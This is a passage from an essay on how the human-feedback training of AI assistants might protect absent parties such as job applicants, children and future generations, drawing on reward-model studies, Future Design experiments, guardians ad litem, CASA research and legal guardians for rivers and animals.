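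Representatives could form one of the groups. Without them, an absent party would not be a group, because the method finds groups in raters' picks. Even with representatives, the group may be too small for the method to work. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an earlier test in which most raters want positive film reviews and a minority wants short ones. They varied the minority's share of the data from 1 to 20 per cent. The minority came close to parity only at about 20 per cent, because a reward model fitted to few ratings predicts a group's preferences poorly. If representatives held five seats in a hundred, the system would be trained to satisfy them using a poor estimate of what they want.

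Their remedy learns from everyone's ratings which qualities people care about, and uses each group's own ratings to estimate how much that group cares about each one. They report win rates up to 20 per cent higher than with the older method. This could suit representatives, who will usually have few ratings. Applicants presumably want clear, accurate summaries, as employers do, so the representatives would mainly have to show where applicants differ from employers. The remedy would probably help less with a concern that ordinary raters rarely express, such as whether a sea wall will last beyond 2100.

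Worst-off training also has to compare one group's scores with another's, but comparisons between answers don't put those scores on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so a developer could subtract ten points from every score in the child's reward model without changing its predictions. The child would then look worse off than everyone else, and training would concentrate on the child. Mukherjee and colleagues restrict the form of the reward models to make groups comparable, which is reasonable in a mathematical analysis. If a representative rated answers for the child, somebody would still have to decide how badly off the child is to begin with, because more ratings wouldn't settle that.

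### Setting a limit on harm

A harm floor protects a party up to a chosen level and otherwise lets the system maximise total welfare. Worst-off training is the extreme case, with the floor as high as it can go. Suppose users gain 8 in total when the assistant gives summary A instead of B, and the applicant loses 5. Let $p$ be the chance of A, and measure welfare against a coin flip between the two, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do. Then

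$$U_{\text{users}}=8\left(p-\tfrac12\right),\qquad U_{\text{applicant}}=-5\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Total welfare is $3(p-\tfrac12)$, so without a floor the assistant always gives A. Users' welfare is then 4 and the applicant's is −2.5. A floor of −0.5 for the applicant requires $-5(p-\tfrac12)\geq-0.5$, so $p$ can be at most 60 per cent. At that limit, users' welfare is 0.8, the applicant's is −0.5, and the total falls from 1.5 to 0.3.

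Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor is equivalent to extra weight for whoever would otherwise fall below it. The applicant starts with a weight of 1, and the floor adds 0.6. This is much smaller than the 19 in the earlier example because the calculation already counts how much she has to lose. At a weight of 1.6, the two summaries are equally good, because $8-1.6\times5=0$, and the floor determines how often the assistant gives each. Without the floor, a developer that set the weight slightly below 1.6 would get A every time, and one that set it slightly above would get B every time. The extra 0.6 is also the rate at which raising the floor reduces total welfare, so raising it by 0.1 reduces welfare by 0.06.

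The floor limits only the applicant's average loss, which may not satisfy someone who argues from fairness. Six times in ten she still gets summary A and loses the full 2.5. The average also covers every query that affects her, so if the assistant helps her with other things, such as cover letters, those gains offset the harm from the summaries and the floor may never take effect. That might be acceptable for one person, but a floor for applicants as a group would let the gains of people with unbroken CVs make up for the losses of people with gaps.

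To test floors on real people's preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues used Community Alignment, a dataset of choices that people in five countries made between chatbot answers. They kept the 2,387 raters who had made at least 20 choices, reduced the answers to 15 features, and estimated how much each rater cared about each feature. They then calculated how every rater would fare under different rules. Pooled RLHF and maximising total welfare both left some raters worse off than random answers would have. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped further as the floor rose.

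Most of the loss came from a few raters whose floors were hard to meet. Leaving one of them out of the calculation benefited everyone else. This finding is less secure than the others, because when the researchers split each person's choices in half and used each half to estimate how each rater's inclusion affected everyone else, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39.

The researchers tested the floor only by calculation. They didn't train a language model with it or ask anyone whether the model's answers had improved. They acknowledge that a fixed list of features may omit things people care about, and that a developer may not know which queries a system will receive. They checked one simplifying assumption, that preferences are linear, by allowing the value of each feature to level off or accelerate. Ignoring such curvature would have reduced total welfare by at most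 4 per cent in any of their four datasets.

The method's main limitation for absent parties is that it needs each person's preferences as an input. All 2,387 people had rated answers themselves. In another of the datasets, respondents chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and "welfare" meant how closely the system's choices matched what respondents wanted. The calculation included the patients only as features, such as how many years they had waited. A harm floor would have protected every respondent from an allocation they disliked, but it would not have protected any patient from going without a kidney.

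In the CV example, a representative would have to estimate the applicant's loss, which is 5. If the representative guesses 2, the floor allows A 75 per cent of the time, and the developer records the applicant at −0.5 when she is really at −1.25. If the representative guesses 10, the recorded loss exceeds the users' gain of 8, so the assistant always gives B and users are at −4. If the representative mistakenly thinks she prefers A, the floor has no effect and she is back at −2.5.

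Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another kind of floor, which removes part of this problem by limiting a party's loss to a fraction of the most it could gain. With a limit of 20 per cent, A can appear at most 60 per cent of the time whether the applicant stands to lose 2, 5 or 10, because the size of the loss cancels out. A representative would still need to know which answer is worse for her and, across many queries, which harms are larger. Exaggerating all the harms equally wouldn't tighten the floor, but it could still change the outcome, because the total the system maximises includes the reported losses. For example, a reported loss of 10 would make the assistant always give B. The developer could prevent this by leaving the party out of the total and protecting it only through the floor, but the party would then get only what the floor guarantees wherever its interests conflicted with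 the users'. Even so, this arrangement may suit people born after 2100, because a hydrologist can say which sea wall is likely to fail sooner, and by how much, without putting a number on what a flood would mean to somebody in 2150.

They also analyse a rule that allows people larger losses when the benefit to everyone is larger, depending on how public-spirited they are. A developer could ask applicants how large a loss they would accept for the sake of better hiring. A trustee who chose a high figure for the four-year-old would be agreeing to a sacrifice that the child would have to make.

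Floors, seats and weights only affect the choice among the available answers. Zero on the welfare scale represents choosing between the two answers by coin flip, so if both answers about custody ignore the child's routine, the child can be above the floor and still be badly served. A representative with half the seats could only pick the less harmful answer.

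## Giving absent parties an advocate before the raters

An advocate can ask for answers beyond those already offered. In the custody case, the advocate could ask the developer for a third piece of advice that takes the child's routine into account. But an advocate has no vote, so the child benefits only if the advocate persuades the raters.

### From a notice to a written rule

Suppose a developer finds that raters keep disagreeing about CV summaries that mention a gap in employment. It could publish a notice describing this class of prompts, with some examples and their competing answers, and invite the applicants' advocate to respond. In a brief of about a page, the advocate would explain what happens to applicants when a summary flags a gap, and ask for a particular kind of answer. This could be an answer no model has produced yet, such as a summary that gives the dates and repeats the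 applicant's explanation if the CV contains one.

Someone would then reply on behalf of employers. A clinic hiring a nurse may need to know that a candidate hasn't practised for two years, and the applicants' advocate has little reason to mention it. Raters who took no part in the dispute would read both documents, compare answers to a sample of the prompts, and write down reasons for their choices. The developer would draft a rule from those reasons, for instance that a summary should state the dates of a gap without calling it a concern, unless the job requires recent practice. The rule would go into the instructions for all later raters and for any language model that grades answers. The advocate should see the draft first, because condensing reasons into a rule can lose protections, as when the condensed criteria left out the moral objection to the sexist manager's plan.

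An advocate can win more or less for absent parties than reserved seats would. In the earlier example, five representatives among 100 raters secured summary B for one applicant in twenty without convincing anybody. An advocate could secure it for every applicant by convincing all the raters, but would get nothing if none were convinced. Exaggeration is also easier to challenge, because the person replying for employers can dispute an inflated claim in the advocate's brief, whereas nobody can argue with a bare rating.

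The applicant still depends on the goodwill of raters who don't know her, but she gains a recorded reason that somebody can dispute later. If the raters read the brief and still prefer the harmful summary, only a harm floor or a rule from the developer would protect her.

The time required depends on whether the developer holds one hearing for each comparison or one for each class of prompts. Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons, with three raters for each. If every comparison had its own brief and reply, which together took half an hour to write and two and a half minutes for each rater to read, the writing would take 50,000 hours and the reading 12,500. If the comparisons fell into 200 classes, and each class needed 16 hours of writing and two hours from each of 15 raters, the total would be 9,200 hours, about a seventh as much. Hearings by class would lose detail, since a rule about gaps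 in general can't take account of the woman who was nursing her mother.

The steps above combine practices from courts and public rule-making, and AI developers don't appear to use anything like them. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether their "dedicated others" would vote or argue. The most similar method in AI research is debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges between them, but neither system speaks for the people the answer would affect.

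### Speaking for the next group in line

Experiments on group decisions give some idea of whether an advocate for absent people changes what others choose. The best known come from Future Design, a research programme that the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed. In these experiments, some participants speak for an "imaginary future generation". Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, credit the first one to Kamijo and colleagues, who ran it at Kochi University of Technology in 2014.

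Groups of three students had ten minutes to choose between option A, which gave the group 3,600 yen to share, and option B, which gave it 2,700. Choosing A cut both options by 900 yen for the next group, which then faced the same choice. If five groups in a row chose A, they would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, or 9,000 in total, compared with 13,500 if all five chose B.

In 35 of the 60 groups, one member drew a card with instructions to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This member's pay still depended on the current group's choice. Of these groups, 60 per cent chose the sustainable option, B, compared with 28 per cent of the 25 groups without a representative.

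Part of this difference could come from the representative's own preference, since the representative had a say in the decision. But the other two members of the group also favoured B more often. By the end of the discussion, 54 per cent of them did, compared with 28 per cent of students in groups without a representative. If a brief moved raters this far, B's share of the trained system's answers would rise from 28 to 54 per cent with the penalty $\beta$ at 1, and from 13 to 57 per cent with $\beta$ at 0.5. However, 10 of the 33 representatives whose final view the researchers recorded favoured A, against the interests of the people they were supposed to speak for.

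The effect may be weaker among raters. The participants were students at a Japanese university who took instructions from professors, and some may have done what they thought the professors wanted. They could also see members of later groups sitting in the waiting room, whereas raters will never see anyone born after 2100. The result itself is also probably less firm than the main statistical test suggests, because the test treated the 60 groups as independent when they formed only 12 chains, in which each group could read its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard.

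The effect did not appear in Dhaka. In *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023) report on the same game with 396 residents of the city, from managers to people living in slums. The sustainable option won in 13 of the 42 groups without a representative and in 12 of the 42 with one, called a "minister of future". In an earlier paper, *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (2017), they found that rural Bangladeshis chose the sustainable option much more often than people in the city did.

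The researchers think the difference between Kochi and Dhaka lies in how much people care about others. A separate test classed about 77 per cent of the Dhaka participants as concerned mainly with their own payoff or with doing better than others. Among groups made up entirely of these people, 12 per cent chose the sustainable option without a representative and 4 per cent with one. But in Kochi, the representative made the most difference in groups with at least one member who wasn't generous. The two results don't fit together well, and nobody could predict from them how a pool of contractors would respond.

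A third arrangement in Dhaka worked far better. Everyone in the group first pretended to belong to the next group and discussed what to ask of the present one. They then returned to their real position and chose, with a secret vote if the choice differed from the request. Of 48 groups, 39 chose the sustainable option. These sessions took place in 2016, a year after the others, and gave people an extra round of discussion, so the role-play may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests an easy addition to the procedure. Before reading the brief, raters could write down what they would ask for if they were the applicant.

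Future Design has also been tried outside the laboratory. In Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, some residents formed groups to speak for an imaginary future generation and negotiated with groups speaking for the present about what the town should become. Unlike the representatives in Kochi and Dhaka, none of them had to hold out alone against opponents. But the town did not also negotiate without the future groups, so it is hard to know how much they affected the agreement. Kuo and colleagues' review of later work includes exercises on municipal water systems and a large survey. In the exercises, taking the future's side led people to very different visions of 2050. In the survey, it made respondents more willing to accept higher water rates.

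### Assigned and sincere dissent

In Kochi and Dhaka, everyone knew that the representative's role had been assigned at random, which may have weakened the representative's arguments. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her co-workers compared devil's advocates, who were told to argue against the majority, with people who really disagreed. Sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking in others. People who heard a devil's advocate were more likely to think up further support for the view they already held. The experiments mainly concerned how people think, so they don't establish that a group with a sincere dissenter reaches a better verdict.

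Nemeth's results favour an advocate who believes the case. Courts manage with lawyers who argue for whoever hires them, but judges have long practice in allowing for that and raters have none. For applicants, the advocate could be someone who has looked for work with a gap in their own CV, and for the sea wall, a hydrologist who thinks the cheaper design is a mistake. An advocate who believes the case may be more inclined to overstate it, which makes the reply more important.

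Acting a part is difficult and unconvincing. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a student assembly whose members had to play people from other backgrounds and struggled to express their concerns. Fulay and Roy, of MIT, built software to play these people instead.

### A language model in the empty chair

They tried the software at a three-day assembly on how a university should cut its carbon emissions. The 19 student delegates had volunteered and already cared about the subject. For half an hour, groups of four or five drafted questions for a panel of experts while the program transcribed what they said. GPT-4o then invented three people missing from the discussion, at least one of them with little interest in sustainability. For each person, it wrote a biography, a list of disagreements with what the students had said, points the students had missed, and a question for the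 panel.

One of these characters, a small business owner called Tony, worried that the university's plans would strain local firms. A student concluded that Tony did care about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it. Two groups later asked the panel about the effects on small businesses, in words close to the program's. Students didn't put most of the generated questions to the panel, in some cases because the questions were too general or repeated what the students had already written.

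The delegates thought the program was good at starting discussions about missing perspectives. Their reported empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability also rose over the day. But they took part in other discussions that day, and there was no comparison group, so Fulay and Roy don't attribute the change to the software. Fulay and Roy also didn't ask any business owners or university staff whether the characters spoke for them. One delegate warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming a poor substitute for inviting them.

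A developer with hundreds of classes of prompts might want a model to write the briefs. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) helps show which parts of a brief a model could write. The researchers gave language models the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans, asked the models eight policy questions, and compared the answers with national surveys. With their main model, GPT-6-sol, the simulated share of a demographic group taking a given position differed from the survey share by 29 percentage points on average. Of the 110 comparisons in which the surveys found one group more favourable than another, the model got the direction right in only 49.

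The same models were quite good at generating arguments. In simulated discussions, they responded to one another and produced reasons for both sides, and the number of distinct reasons nearly doubled over three rounds. Jang and colleagues therefore suggest using them to bring out arguments and perspectives. So a model could list ways a summary might hurt an applicant, but any claim in the brief about what most applicants want should come from asking applicants.

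Models would also make a doubtful audience for the briefs. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the simulated citizens changed sides during the discussions, but in five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion even when each citizen talked only to itself. A developer that replaced its raters with models to save money might see opinions change after a hearing and wrongly credit the brief.

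### People who decide alone

Ordinary raters have little in common with the delegates at an assembly. Most work alone, quickly and for pay, and they have no fellow participants to disappoint. Three experiments in which people decided alone come closer to these conditions, and their results differ.

*Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* adapts the game from Kochi and Dhaka by replacing each group with one person. Kuo and colleagues report that players who first imagined themselves in the next person's position were 15.8 per cent more likely to choose the sustainable option. Each player made 36 choices, 35 of them hypothetical, without knowing which one would determine the real payments.

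Kuo and colleagues then tried something similar in an online survey in Taiwan with 950 valid responses. A random half of the respondents answered five open questions about the lives of future generations and took on the role of someone from those generations. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over a scheme without one by 11 per cent. The respondents received a shopping voucher whatever they chose, and none had to pay the tax. Kuo and colleagues also cite a study in which imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

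The third experiment used letters, the closest of these methods to an advocate's brief. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, recruited American parents through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. All the parents read about two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some read a factual report, while others read letters that a language model had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050, or in the voice of their own child, using the child's name, age and location.

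The analysis covered the 1,654 parents who read both versions. On a seven-point scale, the stranger's letters raised empathy with people living in 2050 by 0.63 points more than the report did, and the child's letters raised it by 0.54. Support for a package of climate policies did not change, with estimated effects of −0.01 and −0.05 points. The parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letters raised the share who did so by an estimated 3 to 4 percentage points, but the margins of error ranged from a 2-point fall to a 9- or 10-point rise. The child's letters did no better than the stranger's.

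The parents who read the report had received the same forecasts, so this experiment shows only that putting the information in a moving letter led people to do little or nothing more in response. It doesn't show that information about absent people has no effect. The letters may even have been counterproductive, because parents who read them thought the good future less likely than parents who read the report did. The comparison is also in some doubt, because the analysis included 659 parents who had read the report but only 515 who had read a stranger's letters and 480 who had read their child's. If more people gave up on the letters than on the report, those who finished them may have been unusually patient or already sympathetic. For an advocate with one page, the result favours presenting evidence over telling a vivid story about the applicant's bad week.

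The subject of the brief may matter as much as how the advocate writes it. In two studies with 1,393 and 1,781 participants, *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* found that people made more selfish choices when those who would benefit later belonged to another group. This held both for groups the researchers invented and for groups based on Japanese and Chinese nationality. Raters in one country may therefore be harder to persuade on behalf of job applicants in another, a situation that will often arise with an assistant used worldwide.

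No one in these experiments compared two answers from an AI system. A developer could test this cheaply by giving some raters the brief and the reply, some the brief alone, and others neither. If 28 per cent of raters choose the fairer CV summary without a brief, the developer would need about 285 raters in each group, making one choice each, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 39 per cent. It would need about 2,050 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 32 per cent.

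The test would have to resemble real working conditions. If the brief and reply take two and a half minutes to read in a ten-minute task, raters paid by the task would have a reason to skip them unless the developer also paid for the reading time. The developer would also have to suspend its usual checks on agreement, because if it screens raters against judgments its staff made before the hearing, raters persuaded by the advocate will look careless.

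Some applicants should rate the same summaries, because a brief can change raters' minds without making their judgments more accurate. If 60 per cent of applicants prefer summary B but only 28 per cent of raters do, a brief that raises the raters' figure to 55 per cent brings them closer to what applicants want. A brief that raises it to 95 per cent leaves them further away than before.

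## Guardians ad litem and other representatives appointed by law

Family courts already appoint people to speak for small children. When parents or the state ask a judge to decide where a child will live, the judge can appoint a guardian ad litem to look after the child's interests in that case only. Like the advocate who addresses the raters, the guardian has no vote. But the guardian can meet the child and read the child's records, and the judge is not a party to the dispute.

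### From appointment to discharge

The rules vary by jurisdiction. Under chapter 107 of the Texas *Family Code*, the grounds for appointing a guardian depend on who brought the case. If a government agency asks the court to end the parents' rights or give someone else legal custody, the judge must appoint a guardian before the full hearing. In a dispute between two parents, like those of the four-year-old, the judge may appoint a guardian or one of two kinds of lawyer, but usually only if this is necessary to establish the child's best interests. The judge must also consider the cost to the parents. If the parents settle everything at home with an assistant's advice, there is no court case in which a judge could appoint a guardian.

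The guardian can be a trained volunteer, a licensed professional or another adult whom the court considers competent. A court order gives the guardian immediate access to the child, and schools and doctors must hand over their records. The guardian must interview both parents, people who know the child well, and the child, if the child is at least four. Our four-year-old would therefore be interviewed, and could tell the guardian about the favourite bedroom and the long car journeys. The guardian must ask what the child wants and consider the answer, but doesn't have to follow it.

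The guardian then recommends an outcome to the judge and explains the reasons in a written report, testimony or both. In a contested case, the parents' lawyers receive any written report at least ten days before the trial. If there is no jury, they can cross-examine the guardian about it. If the parents reach a settlement that the guardian thinks is bad for the child, the guardian can refuse to sign it and explain why. The recommendation doesn't bind the judge, who weighs it with the other evidence.

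The guardian's job normally ends with the case, but if the judge gives custody to the state's child protection department, the child must have a guardian or a lawyer for as long as the department has custody. A guardian is liable for damages over a mistaken recommendation only if the guardian acted in bad faith, recklessly or with gross negligence.

### Arguing for what the child wants

A guardian ad litem argues for the child's best interests. In Texas, a child may also have an attorney ad litem, who must argue for what the child wants if the child understands what it means to have a lawyer and has formed a lawyer-client relationship. When the state brings a case, the judge must appoint both, though one lawyer can hold both roles. A judge may therefore hear a guardian recommend a foster home for a twelve-year-old while the child's lawyer asks for the child to go home.

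The argument for following the child's wishes is that the judge already has to decide what is best. A guardian adds another adult's opinion, and without a lawyer the child's view may reach the judge only through someone who disagrees with it. Crane, Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Ohio CASA Evaluation*, held focus groups with 21 college students who had been in foster care. Participants would have liked a much stronger voice in court and in decisions about where they lived.

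However, a child may ask for something dangerous, or for what one parent has told them to ask for, and a good lawyer may win it. Texas therefore lets the lawyer argue for the child's best interests instead in some circumstances, such as when the child is too immature to have a working relationship with a lawyer, or keeps asking, despite advice, for something that would cause serious injury. If the child also has a guardian in a case brought by the state, the lawyer must make sure the judge hears the guardian's opinion.

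The Family Code calls this exception "substituted judgment", but the lawyer presents a view of what is good for the child, which in medicine would be called "best interests". A developer that used the phrase "substituted judgment" in its instructions to representatives would have to say which meaning it intended.

A lawyer would probably find the four-year-old too immature to give instructions, so the lawyer and the guardian would both argue for the child's best interests. The dispute over whether to follow a person's wishes or argue for her best interests matters more for the job applicant. Texas lawyers who represent parents must abide by the parents' objectives, and there is no obvious reason why a representative shouldn't do the same for an adult job applicant.

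American states use different models. According to OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, some children get a lawyer who takes instructions from them, instead of or in addition to a guardian ad litem. Early research compared volunteers' performance with lawyers', and later research has focused on lawyers.

### Whether court advocates help children

A 1974 federal law required every state to appoint a guardian ad litem for each abused or neglected child in court proceedings. Tuff recounts that King County, Washington, began using trained volunteers in 1977. These volunteers, known as Court Appointed Special Advocates (CASAs), now work in programmes in 49 states that serve more than 200,000 children a year, according to Crane and colleagues.

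It is hard to tell whether CASA volunteers help, because judges who don't have enough of them tend to save them for the most difficult cases. Osborne, Lawson and Manrique-Betanzos (2018), in *Who Gets a CASA?*, say this kind of selection has held back research on the programme. *Who gets a CASA volunteer?* examined the selection among 32,349 Texas foster children over two years so that later studies could correct for it.

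The largest study to attempt the correction is *The effect of CASA on child Welfare permanency outcomes*, which covers 31,754 foster children in Texas. It compares children according to whether a court appointed an advocate for them, whatever the advocate went on to do, and it uses a method called inverse probability weighting. The researchers estimate each child's chance $e_i$ of getting an advocate from what the records show about the child. Each child then counts in the analysis with the weight

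$$w_i=\begin{cases}1/e_i & \text{if the child had an advocate}\\[2pt] 1/(1-e_i) & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

Suppose 80 of every 100 children with a particular troubled history get an advocate. Each of the 80 counts as 1.25 children and each of the other 20 counts as five, so each group represents all 100 children. The method can't correct for anything missing from the records, such as a judge's impression that a father was lying.

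After this correction, children with an advocate still had lower odds of "permanency", which means leaving foster care for a lasting home. They had lower odds of returning to their parents. Among children who didn't return, those with an advocate had higher odds of adoption. Among children who neither returned nor were adopted, those with an advocate had lower odds of a permanent guardianship with relatives.

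The two sides of the public argument describe the size of these effects very differently. NCCPR's *#CASAsoWhite* (2019), a post by a campaign group that wants CASA volunteers to stop advising judges, reports that children with an advocate were 16 per cent less likely to go home and 20 per cent less likely to find permanency of any kind. It adds that Texas CASA paid for the study and chose the researchers. LaValle, who runs the Dallas CASA programme, replied by quoting the following percentages from the study.

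| How the child's case ended | With an advocate | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to parents | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Adopted | 31.1% | 28.4% |
| Permanent guardianship with relatives | 30.5% | 31.8% |
| No permanent home | 9.3% | 8.2% |

In the table, 90.7 per cent of children with an advocate found a permanent home, compared with 91.8 per cent of the others, a difference of about one child in ninety. If children with an advocate had been 20 per cent less likely to find one, as the campaign group claimed, their rate would have been about 73 per cent. The group probably mistook a fall in odds for a fall in probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and cutting the odds by a fifth would lower a 91.8 per cent chance only to about 90 per cent.

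LaValle objects that the researchers counted children whose cases were still open as having no permanent home. If cases with an advocate take longer, this would make the advocates look worse than they are. But it wouldn't explain why more children with advocates were adopted, since open cases would lower the adoption figure too. LaValle adds that the study doesn't separate adoption by relatives from adoption by strangers. If so, the study can't support NCCPR's claim that advocates shift children from relatives to strangers.

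LaValle also objects that judges, not advocates, decide where children live, and the study didn't record what the advocates recommended. The study could still measure the effect of appointing an advocate, but not how that effect came about. Some advocates may have misjudged the parents. Others may have discovered real dangers at home, in which case a lower rate of return would be good for the children. NCCPR replies that an earlier national evaluation found no improvement in safety.

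Caliber Associates, a research firm, conducted that evaluation, the *NCASAA Evaluation Project* (2004), for the national CASA association. NCCPR says the evaluation adjusted carefully for case difficulty and found that advocates prolonged foster care. Crane and colleagues cite it as evidence that children with an advocate get more services and move through the system more promptly. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Neither comes from a disinterested party, and Ohio's CASA association helped commission the report by Crane and colleagues. NCCPR also says the volunteers averaged 4.3 hours a month on white children's cases and 2.67 on Black children's. If that is right, giving every absent party a representative wouldn't guarantee them equal attention.

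The Ohio evaluation made two comparisons, both adjusted for characteristics such as earlier removals from home and the parents' mental health. Within counties that had a programme, children with a volunteer spent less time away from home, were more likely to return to their families and were less likely to re-enter care than children for whom no volunteer was available. The comparison with similar counties that had no programme was much less favourable. In cities, having a volunteer was associated with more changes of placement and, for white children, a lower chance of reunification. It was also associated with more routine health checks.

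The researchers acknowledge that each comparison has a weakness. Children who get a volunteer may differ from their neighbours in ways the records don't show, and counties differ in their courts and services. Nearly fifty years after the first programme began, it is still unclear whether a volunteer improves the outcomes that researchers can measure. LaValle considers the volunteer's main contribution to be acting as a reliable adult in a frightening time. Researchers have measured less of this, and a representative among raters can't offer it to a child.

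### Guardians for rivers and animals

Unlike the four-year-old, some parties will never be able to say whether their guardian got it right. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed that courts appoint guardians for natural objects such as forests and streams, much as they do for people who can no longer manage their own affairs. Anyone who thought a river was in danger could ask a court to appoint a guardian for it. The guardian could sue in the river's name, the court would count damage to the river itself as well as to its human users, and any compensation would go towards restoring it.

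Stone expected the objection that nobody knows what a river wants. He answered that he could tell when his lawn needed water more reliably than a government lawyer could tell whether the United States wanted to appeal a case. His answer works well for needs with visible signs, but knowing that the lawn is dry doesn't tell you whether to water the lawn or the vegetables. A representative of people born after 2100 has the same difficulty in deciding about the sea wall.

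American courts did not adopt the proposal. In the same year, the Supreme Court held in *Sierra Club v. Morton* that an environmental group had not shown standing to challenge a ski resort planned for a California valley. Justice William O. Douglas drew on Stone's essay in his dissent.

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, part of a settlement with the Māori people of the river, makes the Whanganui River a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. Two people act in its name, in an office called Te Pou Tupua. The iwi, or tribes, with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other. Each side must tell the other whom it is considering and invite comments before the two sides jointly appoint the pair.

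The Act gives the pair more guidance than a guardian ad litem gets. They must act in the river's interests and in keeping with four written values, one of which is that the river is a single living whole from the mountains to the sea. They must also report to the tribes, and the Auditor-General audits them. Officials who make certain decisions affecting the river must take its status into account, and any written decision must state how they did so. But unless it expressly provides otherwise, the Act does not affect existing property rights or create rights to water.

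The first holders of the office were Dame Tariana Turia, a former member of Parliament, and Turama Hawira, an educator. The Crown and the tribes appointed them for three years, according to Waatea News' *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (2017). Turia later stepped down and Keria Ponga replaced her, as RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River* reports. The office was still in the Act in August 2025, which shows that two parties with a long history of conflict can share an appointment, but not that the river is in better condition.

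The canton of Zurich had a lawyer for animals, but lost the post by accident. In 1991, 83 per cent of its voters approved the idea, according to Ellner's *Die Stimme der Tiere verstummt* (2010) in the newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. The lawyer worked for the canton and could take part in criminal proceedings on behalf of animal victims, according to the Library of Congress' *Animals Suing Their Owners* (2018). Antoine Goetschel, the third and last holder, took over in 2007 and did the job about half-time for 70,000 francs a year. He once represented a dead pike in a case against the angler who had caught it, but lost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawyers for animals?* (2010).

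Zurich handled between 92 and 190 animal cases a year in the office's last decade, more than any other canton. Valais, which has a little under a quarter of Zurich's population, recorded six in the nine years to 2009. An animal law foundation attributed the difference to the lawyer. That is plausible, but Zurich's veterinary office could also take part in these cases and may have contributed. The average fine in Zurich was only slightly higher, at 520 francs in Goetschel's first 100 days compared with 478 across Switzerland in 2006, according to Swiss News' *Helping animals speak up* (2008).

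In March 2010, 70.5 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give every canton such a lawyer, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Are public advocates for animal rights needed?* reports. Goetschel had warned the campaigners that they were putting the existing post at risk. A month later, Zurich's parliament voted unanimously to bring its laws into line with new federal rules, which allowed only government authorities to represent animals in criminal cases. Nobody in the parliament seems to have noticed that this abolished the post, according to Swissinfo's *Animal lawyer 'accidentally' sacked*. "We voted on something and we didn't know what it meant," a Green politician admitted. A lawyer in the veterinary office took over the work and was to spend about 40 per cent of a full-time job on it.

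### How far the comparison with feedback holds

A guardian who recommends a custody plan has met the child, read the file and heard both parents, while a representative who compares two pieces of custody advice has only what one parent typed. Developers could narrow this gap by giving representatives the rating instructions, the relevant research and a large sample of the assistant's real answers, with personal details removed. But they can't supply the facts about a particular child, because most of the children whom the advice will affect belong to families unknown to anyone involved in training. If the parent leaves out that either parent is violent, the representative will never find out. The representative can at best prefer answers that ask about such things or suggest letting somebody neutral talk to the child.

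Cases in feedback are also hypothetical, which makes a representative's effect easier to test. A court can't run the same child's case twice, so researchers have to rely on weighting and matched counties. A developer can assign a representative to a random half of its prompts, or train one reward model with the representative's ratings and another without them, and compare the results. It could also take closed custody cases, with the families' permission, and show representatives only the question a parent might have typed. If the representatives often prefer advice that conflicts with what the guardian recommended after an investigation, the developer will know how much the missing facts matter.

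A guardian's recommendation affects one child or a few siblings, and the appointment normally ends with the case. A representative's choices influence the system's answers to every similar question until the developer retrains it, so a mistaken preference for alternating-week custody would reach thousands of families. Developers could set an expiry date for any resulting rule and hear the arguments again when it expires. That would limit how long a mistake lasts, but the mistake would still reach just as many people in the meantime.

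Divisions within the group are a harder problem. Texas lets one appointed lawyer represent both parents against the state only if the judge finds that their interests don't conflict and that there is no history of violence between them. Job applicants would fail a similar test, because applicants with gaps in their CVs compete with those without, and a summary that plays down gaps helps the first group at the expense of the second. Separate representatives would deal with that conflict, but not with disagreements among people who have gaps. Small children differ too much for any division into groups to be enough. Alternating weeks with each parent may suit one four-year-old and distress another, and in court each child can have a guardian who recommends something different. A representative in feedback has to settle on a general approach for both. Answers that depend on the child's circumstances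 would help, provided the parent describes them honestly.

The remaining difference is that feedback has no independent judge. The developer would appoint the representative, pay them and decide whether to accept what they say, despite its own interest in pleasing users. Courts and legislatures have rules for most of these problems. Since 2025, Texas has required an amicus attorney, a lawyer who helps the court protect a child's best interests in a private custody dispute, to disclose any financial ties to the court or to the lawyers in the case. Such ties normally disqualify the attorney unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. The judge sets the fee, and the parents pay part of it into a trust account before the final hearing. A developer could likewise pay its representatives through an account that somebody else controls. It could also appoint them jointly with an outside organisation,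 as New Zealand's government does with the tribes, and let an outside panel decide disputed cases and publish its reasons.

Developers can adopt these repairs voluntarily now, but they can also drop them later. Zurich's animal lawyer held a post created by statute and supported by a large popular majority, yet a parliament abolished it without realizing it. A representative whose position rests only on company policy would have less protection, and knowing this could make them object less forcefully.

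## Ombudsmen and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

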